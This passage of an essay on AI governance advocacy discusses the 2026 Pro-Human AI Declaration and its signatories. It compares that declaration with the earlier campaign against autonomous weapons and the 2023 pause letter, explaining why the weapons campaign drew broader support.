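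A coalition of religious groups, trade unions, conservatives and progressives wrote *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans before its launch on 4 March 2026 (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Its 33 principles include something for nearly everyone to like. They would prohibit a race to superintelligence, protect people's data, keep chatbots from exploiting children and hold developers liable for defects (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026). Meredith Whittaker signed, as did Bengio, Russell and Bannon. Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots, DAIR and the AI Now Institute are not on the list of organisations.

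One of the 33 principles is titled "Meaningful Human Control", but here the phrase means that people should be able to understand, guide and override AI systems of any kind. None of the principles specifically addresses autonomous weapons, though one opposes designing AI that can control weapons of mass destruction. The omission is surprising because the launch came five days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. A coalition that ranged from Bannon to progressive Democrats may have found the US military too awkward a subject. Stix and Maas's warning about vagueness also applies here. Some principles, such as labeling AI-generated content, could go straight into a law, but others, such as sharing prosperity broadly, leave all the hard questions unanswered.

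One advantage of the weapons campaign over these efforts was that its supporters didn't have to agree about the future of AI. The case for a pause depends on the belief that AI is about to become extremely powerful, which many ethics researchers regarded as advertising by AI companies. An armed quadcopter that recognises people is alarming even to someone who thinks AI is overrated, and perhaps more so, because they would expect it to shoot the wrong people.

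The order of events also mattered. The AI researchers of 2015 joined an existing campaign and asked for roughly what it already wanted. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wrote its own demand and invited others to sign. Ethics groups resented being brought late into a debate about their own subject. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* objected to treating a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts on its risks. Campaigners against killer robots had no such complaint, because they ran the campaign and the researchers gave them the technical authority they lacked.

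Campaigners also had a forum for their demand, since diplomats in Geneva were already discussing these weapons, and a treaty banning them would have had earlier examples to follow. A worldwide ban on superintelligence has no forum or precedent that fits it closely.

Finally, few AI companies made money from autonomous weapons in 2015, so Hassabis and Musk could oppose them at no cost to their businesses, and critics of the industry had little reason to suspect a marketing trick. A pause, by contrast, would have cost the laboratories a great deal. Opposing the weapons is riskier now that the Pentagon is an important customer, and the head of an AI company who signed a similar letter today might lose a contract over it.
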